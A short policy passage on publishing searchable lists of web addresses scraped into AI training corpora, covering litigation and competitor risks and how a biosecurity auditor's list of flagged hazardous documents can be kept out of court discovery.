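The EDPB describes publishing scraped web addresses in a searchable form as good practice, so that people can find out whether their data is in a corpus. Authors could also use the list to prepare a lawsuit, and competitors could use it to copy the developer's sources. A developer could reduce these risks by letting people look up only one address at a time and limiting the number of searches. The search tool should not show which pages the hazard filter removed.

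Copyright litigation could also expose a list of hazardous documents. Many of the papers a biosecurity auditor flags will be under copyright, so a publisher might subpoena the auditor's notes to show that the developer copied its journals. The court's confidentiality rules would restrict who could read the notes, but lawyers and technical experts could see them without being vetted to handle weapons-related material. The auditor can avoid this by leaving the list in the secure room and taking away only the totals and a random number for each flagged document, which can't be matched to the document without the developer's key.
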